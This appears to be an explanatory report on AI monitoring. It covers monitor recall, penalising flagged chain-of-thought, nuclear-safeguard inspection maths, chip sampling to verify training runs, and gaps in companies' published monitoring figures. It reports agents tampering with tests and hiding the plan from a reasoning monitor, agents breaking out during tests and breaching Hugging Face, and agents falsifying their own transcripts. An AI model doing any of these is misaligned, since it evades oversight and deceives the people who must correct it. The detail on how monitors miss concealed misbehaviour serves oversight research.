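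An operator could run an experiment like the Danish letters by telling a model in some randomly chosen test sessions that a monitor will read its work, telling it in the others that nobody will, and comparing the results. Detecting a difference between misbehavior in 1% and 2% of sessions, with the usual error rates, would take about 2,500 sessions in each group. If the model behaves worse when told that nobody will read its work, clean results from watched traffic don't apply to unwatched traffic. If there is no difference, the model may behave equally well in both cases, or it may not have believed what it was told.

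### Training against a monitor

Recall can decline even if nobody changes their behaviour. Suppose 100 accounts are misusing a service. The monitor catches 95% of the 80 obvious ones and 20% of the 20 subtle ones, so its recall is 80%. The operator bans every account it catches. Of the 20 that remain, four are obvious and 16 are subtle. At the same detection rates, the monitor's recall on these is 35%, because the bans removed most of the accounts that it was good at recognising.

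Training can change a model's behaviour in the same way, with more serious effects. If a developer uses reinforcement learning to penalise everything a monitor flags, the model can get the same reward by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) tested this on coding tasks in which an agent had to make a program pass a set of tests. Some agents cheated by tampering with the tests, and they often stated the plan in their written reasoning. An older model, GPT-4o, monitored that reasoning and caught them easily. The researchers then lowered an agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning.

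The penalty made the agent cheat less and solve more tasks honestly than an agent trained without it. But the agent still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cases because the agent no longer mentioned its plan in its reasoning. The monitor was given only the reasoning in this part of the experiment, so one that also read the agent's actions might have caught more.

Flag counts can become misleading after a penalty is introduced. Suppose that before the penalty, an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and the monitor flags 80 of them. After it, the agent cheats in 40 runs and the monitor flags two. Flags have fallen by 97.5% and cheating by 60%, but the number of undetected cheating runs has risen from 20 to 38. The developer can no longer rely on the monitor to reveal this increase.

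OpenAI has a policy of not feeding its monitors' results directly into individual training rewards, but it can still act on what the monitors find. In the 2025 study, for instance, the agent discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all of its training tasks. Staff noticed both and fixed the bugs that made them possible, and the cheating rate dropped. Fixing a bug removes the opportunity to cheat without giving the model a reason to conceal its reasoning.

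The word "directly" still allows some indirect pressure. If a developer turns each misbehaviour it catches into a new test and keeps adjusting its models until they pass, it gradually favours models whose misbehaviour it doesn't catch. OpenAI acknowledges this risk in its work on metagaming. A developer can partly reduce the risk by keeping one monitor only for measurement and not using its verdicts to train models or choose between them.

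Keeping to such a policy has proved difficult. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let graders see the written reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during some of their training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect particular features of a model's behaviour. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers this fairly convincing evidence against a large, obvious effect. But the same data would also fit a model that had learned to leave out only rare and serious thoughts, such as a wish for power. That could hide evidence of misalignment, and later models trained partly on this model's outputs could inherit the problem.

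Anthropic has accidentally let graders see its models' reasoning during training more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood adds that preventing such errors had not been a top priority because Anthropic's risk report did not depend much on trusting its models' reasoning. Operators whose monitors do depend on that trust should check in every training run that no grader can see the reasoning.

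OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that models have difficulty deliberately shaping their written reasoning, so an attempt to mislead a monitor through that reasoning might well fail. This limitation may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase this control. Models that are better at predicting text can also solve more without writing out any reasoning. Neither ability is a perfect measure of monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. An operator that relies on reading the reasoning should therefore remeasure its monitor's recall for each new model and have another monitor that judges actions alone.

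## Inspecting companies and states from outside

A company can audit its own AI systems because it holds the transcripts. Regulators do not have them, and neither does a government that wants to check whether a rival is keeping to their agreement about AI. Companies are unlikely to give outsiders continuous access to trade secrets and customers' conversations, and states are even less likely to give it to foreign inspectors, so outsiders have to rely on a few other kinds of evidence.

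| Evidence | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Harm that the company has noticed | The company may have missed it, or may keep quiet |
| Requests for records | Details of an incident or of a model's training | The outsider must know what to ask for, and the records must still exist |
| Random or short-notice inspections | Whether the records match what is on the site | Inspectors can visit only sites they know about |
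| Counts of chips | How large a model the owner could train | The count doesn't show what the chips are doing |
| Power use | Roughly how many chips a site can run | Factories and ordinary computing use a lot of power too |
| Whistleblowers | Things the company or state is hiding | Somebody has to take a personal risk |

A site's power use gives only an upper limit on the number of chips it is running. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling (an assumed figure), a site that draws 140 megawatts can run at most 100,000 chips, but it could be running far fewer, or none.

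### What governments can demand now

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Act's articles on these models, as passed in 2024, do not provide for surprise visits.

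The summer's break-ins are an early test of these powers. In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, asking for more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings, although *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, describes the requests as an investigation. In early December it was still assessing the replies, and people familiar with the matter expected proceedings to open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

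The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' models broke out during tests. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If it doesn't, the Commission has little authority over internal research, where the worst known incidents began.

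The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its own deadlines.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
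|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

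California defines a critical safety incident fairly narrowly. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, though it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. A break-in that results in stolen data but no injuries may fall outside it.

In both places, the reporting period starts only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI's agents first breached Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, but OpenAI's staff didn't realise until 20 July that their own agents were responsible. A five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the breach. Anthropic discovered the January 2026 break-in in August, so even a 24-hour deadline would have produced a report more than six months after the break-in.

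Reporting rules depend on the company's own monitoring. Suppose a company notices 40% of its serious incidents and reports 90% of those. The regulator then learns of 36% of the company's serious incidents. If the company improves its monitoring and notices 80%, its reports double although its models behave no worse. A regulator who ranks companies by the number of incidents they report would penalise the companies that monitor most thoroughly.

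Even this much does not exist yet between states. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the September summit between Presidents Trump and Xi ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes matching statements from both. But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that in remarks released on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave no start date and no details of how the alerts would work. A warning channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding after an accident, but it gives neither government a way to check what the other leaves out.

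### How nuclear inspectors set their targets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has checked compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than 50 years. Its task resembles monitoring AI, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. The agency bases its inspections on three numbers: the amount of missing material that matters, the time within which it must detect a loss, and the probability of detection it aims for.

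The IAEA's threshold is the "significant quantity", which its 2022 safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses during processing. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency bases this threshold on the harm the material could do, and the time allowed for detection starts when a state has diverted that much. The agency plans both for a state taking the whole quantity at once and for one collecting it in small amounts over a year.

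The IAEA estimates the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn stolen nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. In its 2001 glossary, the agency says the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, and gives goals of one month, three months and one year for different materials.

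The last column of the next table applies min(1, T/τ), the formula from the section on deadlines, to these goals. This calculation assumes that the theft happens at a random moment and that an inspection at the end of each period always detects the loss.

| Material | Conversion time | Goal | Chance that an inspection comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month | 23–33% |
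| The same materials in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month | 23–70% |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months | 33–100% |
| Low-enriched uranium or thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year | 25–100% |

The goals match the slow end of each range, except for pure metal, where they allow even more time. The time available for detection is somewhat longer than the times in the table, because conversion time doesn't include moving the material or assembling the weapon. The agency may also accept slower detection in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material.

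The target probability is a decision about effort and does not follow from the window. In 2001 the agency used 90% for high and 20% for low, and the 2022 glossary adds a medium level of 50%. To turn the target into a number of items to check, it uses

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items in store, β is the accepted chance of missing the theft, and D is the number of items a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity.

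Suppose a store has 1,000 containers, each holding 1 kilogram of plutonium, and the smallest theft that matters is 8 kilograms. A thief would have to empty eight containers. To have a 90% chance of opening at least one of the eight, inspectors must check 251 containers. A 50% chance requires 83 checks, and a 20% chance requires 28. If each container held 4 kilograms, the thief would need to empty only two, and a 90% chance would require 684 checks. These numbers depend on the definition of the smallest theft that matters, and an AI treaty would need an equivalent definition.

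The formula assumes that an inspector who opens an emptied container will recognise the problem. A thief who takes a little from many containers leaves more evidence, but each piece is harder to detect, so the IAEA divides its sample between quick checks for missing items and precise measurements for small losses. It warns that the detection probability it achieves can be lower than the target for this reason. Selecting a container to inspect and recognising a problem in it are separate steps, which correspond to sampling rate and recall.

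Random timing lets the agency cover more with fewer visits. For most routine inspections, it gives a state at least 24 hours' notice at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and at least a week elsewhere. It may carry out some inspections without notice. At plants that make reactor fuel, the operator files its operating data in near real time, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them that day.

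These visits work only if the evidence lasts. If signs of misuse remain visible for *d* days and inspectors make *m* visits a year on independent random dates, then approximately

chance that a visit finds evidence still there = 1 − (1 − d/365)^m

With four visits a year and evidence that lasts 30 days, the chance is 29%. Tripling the visits to 12 raises it to 64%. Keeping four visits but making the evidence last six months raises it to 94%. For AI, where the evidence is mostly stored data, record-keeping rules may therefore achieve more than extra inspectors.

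In the early 1990s, the agency learned that some states had nuclear material at sites they had not declared. Inspections of declared sites could not have found this material, however large the samples. In 1997, the agency responded with a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more kinds of location. It now also assesses a state's nuclear activities as a whole.

### Checking training runs by sampling chips

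Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, adapted this approach to AI. (Chinchilla was a large language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The aim is to verify rules on large training runs, such as a limit on their computing power or a ban on certain training data, without showing inspectors the model or the data. It works like this:

1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each specialised AI chip, starting from the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make such chips efficiently.
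2. Software built into each chip copies the part of the model in its memory at random moments and stores a hash of the copy. The owner keeps the copy itself.
3. The owner also keeps a record of each training run, with the data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory. They check the serial number, look for physical tampering and read the stored hashes.
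5. For each hash, the owner must produce a training record that leads to it. On isolated computers that both sides trust, they retrain the model over a few short stretches to check that the record is genuine, and a program checks that the run obeyed the rules.

Inspectors need to find only one of the chips used in a run. Thousands of chips hold pieces of the same model, and if inspectors obtain a hash from any of them, the owner must account for the whole run.

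Shavit calculates how many chips the inspectors must check. For a run that they want to find within 30 days, the formula comes down to

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − uv)

where p is the desired chance of success, u is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs, and v is the chance that a chip in the run stored at least one hash. Take an owner with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ calculations. Finishing it in 30 days would take about 3,800 chips, so u is 3.8%. A chip that stores a hash every ten days on average has a 95% chance of storing at least one in that time. For a 90% chance of success, inspectors need to check about 63 chips every 30 days. Spreading the run over a longer time with fewer chips hardly helps the owner, because each chip then faces more inspections.

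The guarantee applies only to runs at least twice the permitted size. Until a run passes the limit, its hashes look like those of a legal run, so in a run twice that limit, only hashes from the second half can reveal the violation.

Shavit assumes the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of 10²⁵ calculations anywhere would then take about 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate is roughly proportional to the number of chips, so ten times as many chips would require about 2,300 inspectors. Fewer checks are needed if the rule applies only to larger runs. With ten million H100s and a limit of 1.3 × 10²⁶ calculations, about 6,000 checks a year would be enough.

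The scheme also needs a reliable way to recognise forged training records. This is harder than working out how many inspectors are needed, and Shavit presents it as an open problem. Existing methods rely on rules of thumb, and researchers have defeated some of them. A state's inspectors would also face an owner willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original training. The chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there was no dependable way to distinguish it from AI training. Until there is, some chips must be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the owner agrees to have monitored.

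### Why 59 chips can be enough

Suppose 5% of the chips in a facility carry evidence of a forbidden run. Inspectors who check 59 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding the run, because the chance that all 59 are clean is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. The number of chips they need to check is practically the same whether the facility has 10,000 chips or 100,000.

The inventory has to be complete. Suppose the facility has 10,000 chips, 500 of them carry evidence, and half of those 500 are missing from the inspectors' list. The share of listed chips that carry evidence falls to 2.6%, and the inspectors' chance of finding any falls to 78%. If all 500 are missing, the chance is zero, and the inspectors will mistakenly but honestly report that the facility is clean.

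The evidence also has to survive, and the inspectors have to recognise it. If only 60% of the chips involved still carry readable evidence, inspectors have an 83% chance of finding it with 59 checks and need 99 to get back to 95%. If the owner can erase the evidence before the visit, no number of checks is enough.

Inspectors must also draw the 59 chips from the whole list. Chips in one training run usually sit close together, so a sample from one rack may include only chips from the run or none at all. The result applies only to runs that use a large share of the facility's chips. For a run that uses 0.5% of the chips, inspectors need 598 checks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip it uses.

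### More than one line of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Brundage, 2025) treats chip inspections as one safeguard among several. It describes six largely independent layers: one consists of security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are meant to cover rules on both training and deploying models, such as a rule that states must evaluate a model's risks to international security before deploying it widely.

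Separate devices address a weakness in the 2023 design, which relies entirely on software inside the chip. An owner with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat that software, and a rival state may suspect the chipmaker of leaving a back door. A device that both sides have examined could be easier to trust, and might also work with older chips that lack the security features.

The benefit of several layers depends on how independent they are. If each of six layers has a 40% chance (an invented figure) of exposing a violation and they fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 95%. If a single flaw disables all three technical layers, the three that rely on people still have a 78% chance of exposing it. Brundage concludes that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but only after significant progress on unsolved technical problems.

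*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for tracking chips, because secret data centres look hard to detect. Power use and satellite images could therefore supplement a directory of chips, but would be a weak substitute for it. The report also discusses limits on the networking equipment that joins chips together, which would make it harder to turn many small clusters into one large one. It sketches how states could check that every frontier project follows a safety case, an argument with evidence that the system is safe. It also notes that an AI system, unlike nuclear material, might work against its own inspection, and that building checks that can withstand highly capable AI adversaries may be very difficult. Agents in the Hugging Face incident had already falsified parts of their own transcripts.

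### Can partial verification work between states?

People who think outsiders can detect a secret AI project point to the size of such projects. A frontier training run needs thousands of expensive chips from a handful of factories, a great deal of electricity and cooling, and a large staff. Each of these gives an outsider a chance to notice. If 50 people know about a secret project and each has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 92%, compared with 23% if only five people know. The chances aren't actually independent, because the same loyalty or fear may keep all 50 quiet. Still, as in the inspection games above, a moderate chance of exposure may deter a state that would break the rules only if it could go on looking innocent.

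Sceptics reply that dangerous models may stop needing large projects. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a limit set today will let through more capable models each year. To keep catching models of the same capability, inspectors have to look for ever smaller runs. If the computing needed halves every year, the number of checks doubles every year, and after three years the 232 inspectors become about 1,860. A treaty could fund that many, but eventually the runs would be small enough to do on untracked chips. Shavit accepts that the scheme depends on large-scale training remaining important. Hundreds of thousands of older chips without the security features were already in use by 2023, and because of them inspectors can't reliably detect runs below a certain size.

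Dividing a run among many companies seriously weakens chip sampling only when the regulator can inspect just some of those companies or has a directory that leaves some out. Suppose a run uses 5,000 chips, divided equally among 20 companies with 100,000 chips each. Inspectors who check 59 chips at one company have only a 14% chance of finding the run. If they check 59 at each of the 20, the chance rises to 95%. For this reason, Shavit proposes treating the world's chips as a single stock. That requires nearly every country with many chips to take part, which is more a political problem than a statistical one.

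The strongest objection, which the scheme cannot answer, is that inspecting chips does nothing about copies of a model whose weights are already public or stolen. Verifying how everyone uses those copies would mean policing personal computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds. If a developer might release or lose a model soon after training, the time to prevent harm can run out on the day the run ends, so an inspection up to 30 days later may come too late. Shavit suggests checking chips continuously and setting the alarm at a fraction of the limit, so that inspectors find the run before it is complete. An alarm at a quarter of the limit needs about four times as many checks.

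## Measuring what the monitoring misses

Anyone who relies on a monitoring system, whether its operator or a foreign inspector, needs to know how many bad cases it misses. The flags can't show this, so the operator has to test the system on cases it has identified as bad by other means. The operator can write such cases, take them from past incidents, or look for them by reading unflagged sessions at random. OpenAI's October 2026 account of its internal monitoring lists all three methods, along with red-teaming, in which people attack the system to test it.

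### Planted test cases

A planted test case is an artificial transcript of bad behavior that the operator puts into the monitoring system to see whether the system catches it. According to GovAI, both OpenAI and Anthropic test their offline monitoring with such transcripts, which contain harmful actions a misaligned model might take.

The operator knows the right answer for every planted case, and can write cases about harms that have never happened. It can also write enough cases to estimate a monitor's recall precisely. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 planted cases, the 95% range for its recall is 71% to 87%, which narrows to 77% to 82% if it flags 800 of 1,000.

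Planting more test cases doesn't correct a recall estimate if the cases differ from real ones. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of blatant sabotage and 30% of subtle sabotage. If 80% of the planted cases are blatant, its measured recall is 78%. If 80% of real cases are subtle, its true recall is 42%, and planting a thousand more cases in the same mix would still give an estimate of about 78%. An operator should therefore publish recall separately for each kind of case, so that readers can weight the figures by their own guess about the real mix.

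Recall measured on attacks written for testing can be too high or too low. It may be too high because people write attacks that are too obvious, because an AI model asked for hundreds of them keeps repeating a few plots, or because the monitor reacts to something artificial in the text rather than to the bad behaviour. It will be too low for ordinary misbehaviour if testers set out to write the hardest cases they can.

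Planted cases are also limited to what testers can imagine. Sheahan notes that developers can't learn everything in a laboratory, because some failures appear only in real-world use. Before July 2026, few testers would have thought to write a case like the Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of agents worked together.

An operator can make planted cases more realistic by taking a real, harmless session and changing a few steps. To test them, it can show a reviewer 100 pairs, each with one planted case and one real incident, and ask which is which. A reviewer who can't tell them apart will get about 50 right. If the reviewer gets 90 right, the planted cases have some feature that gives them away, and a monitor could be reacting to it too. A score near 50 suggests that the planted cases match real incidents in style, but it doesn't show that they cover the right kinds of harm.

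The test should also include the human reviewers, who must not know which cases are planted. Somebody outside the review team needs to keep the list of planted cases and step in before a reviewer closes an innocent customer's account or stops real work. The operator should leave planted cases out of its incident counts and withhold some from the staff who improve the monitor, so that they can't tune it to the test.

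Human reviewers have little time to read planted cases. Anthropic's reviewers do about 50 reads a week, so five planted cases a week would take up a tenth of their reading. That would still add up to 260 cases a year. If the reviewers recognised 90% of them, the 95% confidence interval would be 86% to 93%, which is precise enough to be useful.

### Recorded incidents

Past incidents are realistic, but the record contains only those that people or the monitor found. Fried and Sabin report that any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case for safety and alignment teams to review, and can appeal to senior leadership if overruled. This is a sensible way to collect incidents, but employees are much more likely to notice a deleted file than slightly careless research. The monitor itself finds other incidents, so it will do well when the operator tests it on those.

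OpenAI once reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees catch only obvious cases. Suppose there are 100 bad sessions, half obvious and half subtle. The monitor flags all 50 obvious ones and ten of the subtle ones, so its recall is 60%. If employees report 20 sessions, all obvious, the monitor will have flagged every one of them, and its recall will appear to be 100%.

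In October 2026, OpenAI published more informative scores from a test of its monitoring on recorded incidents. The smallest number of incidents that could produce all of the percentages is 93, and the last column assumes that number.

| Monitoring's verdict | Share of incidents | Incidents out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 79.6% | 74 |
| At least security review | 90.3% | 84 |
| At least misalignment review | 91.4% | 85 |

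On this assumption, eight incidents would have gone to neither kind of review. The 95% range for the share rated urgent is about 70% to 87%. That range accounts only for chance variation, and the true share among all incidents, including undiscovered ones, could easily fall below it.

The relevant row depends on how soon the harm could happen. If an agent can do its damage within an hour, an incident that waits in an ordinary review queue is nearly as bad as a missed one, so the relevant score is 79.6%. For a flaw in code that nobody will run for a month, 91.4% is more relevant.

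OpenAI also compared three monitor models on the 93 incidents. They rated 19 (20.4%), 59 (63.4%) and 74 (79.6%) of them urgent. For an operator that can review only a random sample of sessions, switching from the weakest model to the strongest would increase the number of real incidents rated urgent as much as reviewing almost four times as many sessions with the weakest.

The comparison is more trustworthy than the individual scores, since an unusually easy or hard set of incidents affects all three models. It can still be unfair if one of the models helped find the incidents. A low score may mean that a model detected the problem but applied a stricter threshold for urgency, and a model that rated every session urgent would score 100%. Readers therefore need to know how many harmless sessions each model rates urgent before they can say which is best.

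OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident shares the main weakness of this test, because the company already knew what had happened. An operator can reduce the problem by keeping a separate score for incidents that victims or other outsiders reported first and that came to light after it finished building the current monitor. This leaves fewer cases, but the monitor's developers could not have tuned it to them.

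### Random audits of unflagged activity

Reading a random sample of unflagged sessions, as in the earlier estimate with six missed cases, avoids both problems. The sessions are real, and they enter the sample whether or not anyone noticed something wrong. An audit can also find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for, if the reviewer recognises them.

A random sample can easily miss rare events. An operator who finds no bad sessions in it learns that they are uncommon, but not whether the monitor caught most of them or almost none.

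These tests work best when the operator uses each to correct the others. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of planted cases, but a random audit finds three cases it missed and suggests a recall nearer 60%. That estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only three cases, but the operator can read them, see what they have in common, and write 100 new planted cases like them. If the monitor catches only 20 of those, the operator has learned with little extra work that the original planted cases were too easy.

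### From a flag to a response

Catching a bad case takes more than a good monitor. The session has to reach the monitor, the flag has to survive any later filters, and a person has to recognise the problem and pass it to someone who can act. If the operator measures each step on the cases that reach it, then

end-to-end recall = coverage × pipeline recall × escalation rate

Pipeline recall here means the share of monitored bad cases that reach human review. The escalation rate is the share of those cases that reviewers correctly pass on for a response.

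In a hypothetical system, coverage is 85%, pipeline recall is 80% and reviewers escalate 90% of the bad cases they see. Multiplying these rates gives 61%, so nearly four in ten bad cases get no response. Even with perfect pipeline recall, the system would respond to only 77% of bad cases. With the original recall and escalation rates, an operator that monitors a random 5% of sessions would respond to 3.6% of bad cases.

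The time lag reduces the figure further. Suppose the harm window is six hours and a responder learns of 80% of the escalated cases within that time. The next table shows how 200 planted cases move through the whole system.

| Step | Cases left | Share of previous step | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 200 | – | 100% |
| Reaches a monitor | 170 | 85% | 85% |
| Reaches human review | 136 | 80% | 68% |
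| Reviewer escalates it | 122 | 90% | 61% |
| Responder learns of it within six hours | 98 | 80% | 49% |

An operator who publishes only the 80% pipeline recall would make its monitoring look much more effective than the last row shows. Some published figures cover even fewer stages. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of these attacks reach human review, although later filters can discard flagged transcripts.

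Following planted cases from start to finish is better than measuring each step separately, because the steps can interact. For example, the same subtle cases may be hard for the monitor, the filters and the people. But the operator can plant cases only in traffic it knows about, so if it has overlooked a whole group of agents, its measured coverage will be too high.

Coverage also has to mean the share of bad cases that reach a monitor, which may differ from the share of all traffic that does. If agents or users behave worse where nobody is watching, a system that covers 85% of traffic might cover only 60% of the bad cases. End-to-end recall would then be 43% instead of 61%, before accounting for delay.

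Detection delay should be measured from when the bad behaviour starts, but a planted transcript usually enters the system already finished. If the monitor normally receives transcripts only when sessions end, the test omits the time between the start of the bad behaviour and the end of the session. For runs as long as those in Anthropic's break-ins, that could be many hours. A median delay can also mislead, because the slowest detection may be the one that matters most for preventing damage. If a system detects nine cases in ten within ten minutes and the tenth after three days, its median delay is still under ten minutes.

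### Reported and measured coverage

Coverage seems the easiest of these figures to check, because it only requires counting. In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic was unmonitored. Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research later estimated that 75% to 94% of a broader class of internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

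The two figures can both be right, because their denominators differ. The March figure is a share of coding-agent traffic only. The testers' figure is a share of all internal agent traffic that went through the Responses API, one of the interfaces to OpenAI's models, and used a model at least as strong as GPT-5.5. For the part of this traffic that came from the coding agent Codex, the testers estimated 99.2%. If coding agents produced 60% of the traffic and had 99.9% coverage, and the rest had 60% coverage, the total would be 84%, well inside the testers' range. (The 60% figures are invented.)

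Eligible traffic is supposed to reach a monitor, but errors or overload can prevent some of it from arriving. Even the broader class excludes agents that run on OpenAI's internal research service, because the testers could not determine how much traffic that service handles. If it handled as much as the measured class, coverage of the two together could range from about 38% to 97%, depending on how much of the service's traffic OpenAI monitors.

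Measured coverage also depends on whether sessions or actions are counted. Suppose 990 short sessions contain ten actions each and ten long ones contain 1,000 each. A monitor that reads all the short sessions and none of the long ones covers 99% of sessions but only about half of the actions. An agent also has the most opportunity to do harm in the long sessions.

To measure coverage properly, an operator should take its list of all sessions from a source other than the monitoring system, such as the records it uses to charge departments for computing, because a session that never reached the monitor may be missing from the monitor's own logs. The operator can then check whether each session, or each one in a random sample, is among the transcripts that the monitor read.

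### Judging a published claim

GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot assess the overall effectiveness of Anthropic's or OpenAI's offline monitoring from what the companies have published. The left column of the next table lists GovAI's five recommendations to companies. The right column restates them as questions that readers can ask about a company's claims about its monitoring.

| GovAI's recommendation | What to ask about a published figure |
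|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored in each type of deployment | What is the denominator, who counted it, and did a monitor read the traffic or was it only eligible? |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | Does the figure count flags, or cases that actually reached a person? |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Did the reviewers know that they were looking at a test? |
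| Report the time between an attack and its detection | When does the clock start, and how slow are the slowest cases? |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to hypothetical real ones | Who wrote the attacks, and had the monitor's developers seen them? |

The two recommendations about synthetic attacks depend on the last one, because those percentages are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. The last recommendation is also the hardest to verify, because nobody has a representative collection of real attacks for comparison.

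Readers also need the false positive rate and the number of test cases. The false positive rate matters because an operator can raise recall by flagging more, until reviewers can no longer keep up. The number of cases determines how precise the recall figure is. Suppose a company reports that its monitor catches 95% of attacks, based on 19 of 20 planted cases. The 95% confidence interval is then 76% to 99%. If the company counted only flags, and later filters keep 80% of the flagged attacks, the share of attacks that reaches a person falls to 76%. With 85% coverage and reviewers who escalate 90% of the attacks they see, the company would respond to about 58% of attacks.

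OpenAI's October scores are fairly good evidence on the question about human review, because they show where the monitoring would have sent each incident. But they cover recorded incidents, so they can't replace the same figures for synthetic attacks, which can represent harms nobody has found yet.

Scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company writes its own test. A company that reports catching 60% of difficult planted cases may have better monitoring than one that reports catching 95% of easy ones. Ranking companies by these scores would encourage them to write easy tests. An outside organisation could make the scores comparable by running a common set of planted cases through each company's system, although it would have to adapt the cases to each company's tools and replace them regularly.

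### What a company could keep secret

A company could reply that publishing all this would help the people and models it is trying to catch. A table of coverage for each type of deployment would show them where the company isn't monitoring. Published test cases may end up in the training data of later models, making the cases useless as tests. Incidents can also involve other organisations. According to Fried and Sabin, OpenAI says that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay publishing details.

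The objection to publishing coverage rates is strongest for settings with low coverage. Where coverage is high, publishing the rate may even deter misuse, as long as the company keeps secret which sessions it selects. A company could publish exact figures for well-covered settings and combine the others into one total, or describe gaps only after closing them. It could also publish end-to-end recall for all its internal traffic without revealing much about any one setting.

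The worry about test cases justifies withholding the cases, but not the score, the number of cases or a description of who wrote them. None of GovAI's five recommendations requires a company to publish its transcripts or the instructions it gives its monitors.

When details really are sensitive, a company can let outsiders examine them in confidence, as OpenAI did with the testers who estimated its monitoring coverage. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of access to the company's code, its monitors' instructions and about a dozen of its staff. The testing produced a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. The leaders of METR and Redwood Research received a 38-page redacted version, and the public received a brief summary.

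The value of such a summary depends on who controls it. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI could remove anything it judged confidential or sensitive, and that METR had no independent right to describe what was removed, a right it has had in some of its other projects. METR endorses each finding in the summary, so readers have good reason to trust those findings, but they can't tell how much the removed material would change their assessment of the monitoring. A better agreement would let the company remove technical details but allow the outside reviewers to state, in their own words, whether the removed material makes the monitoring look better or worse.
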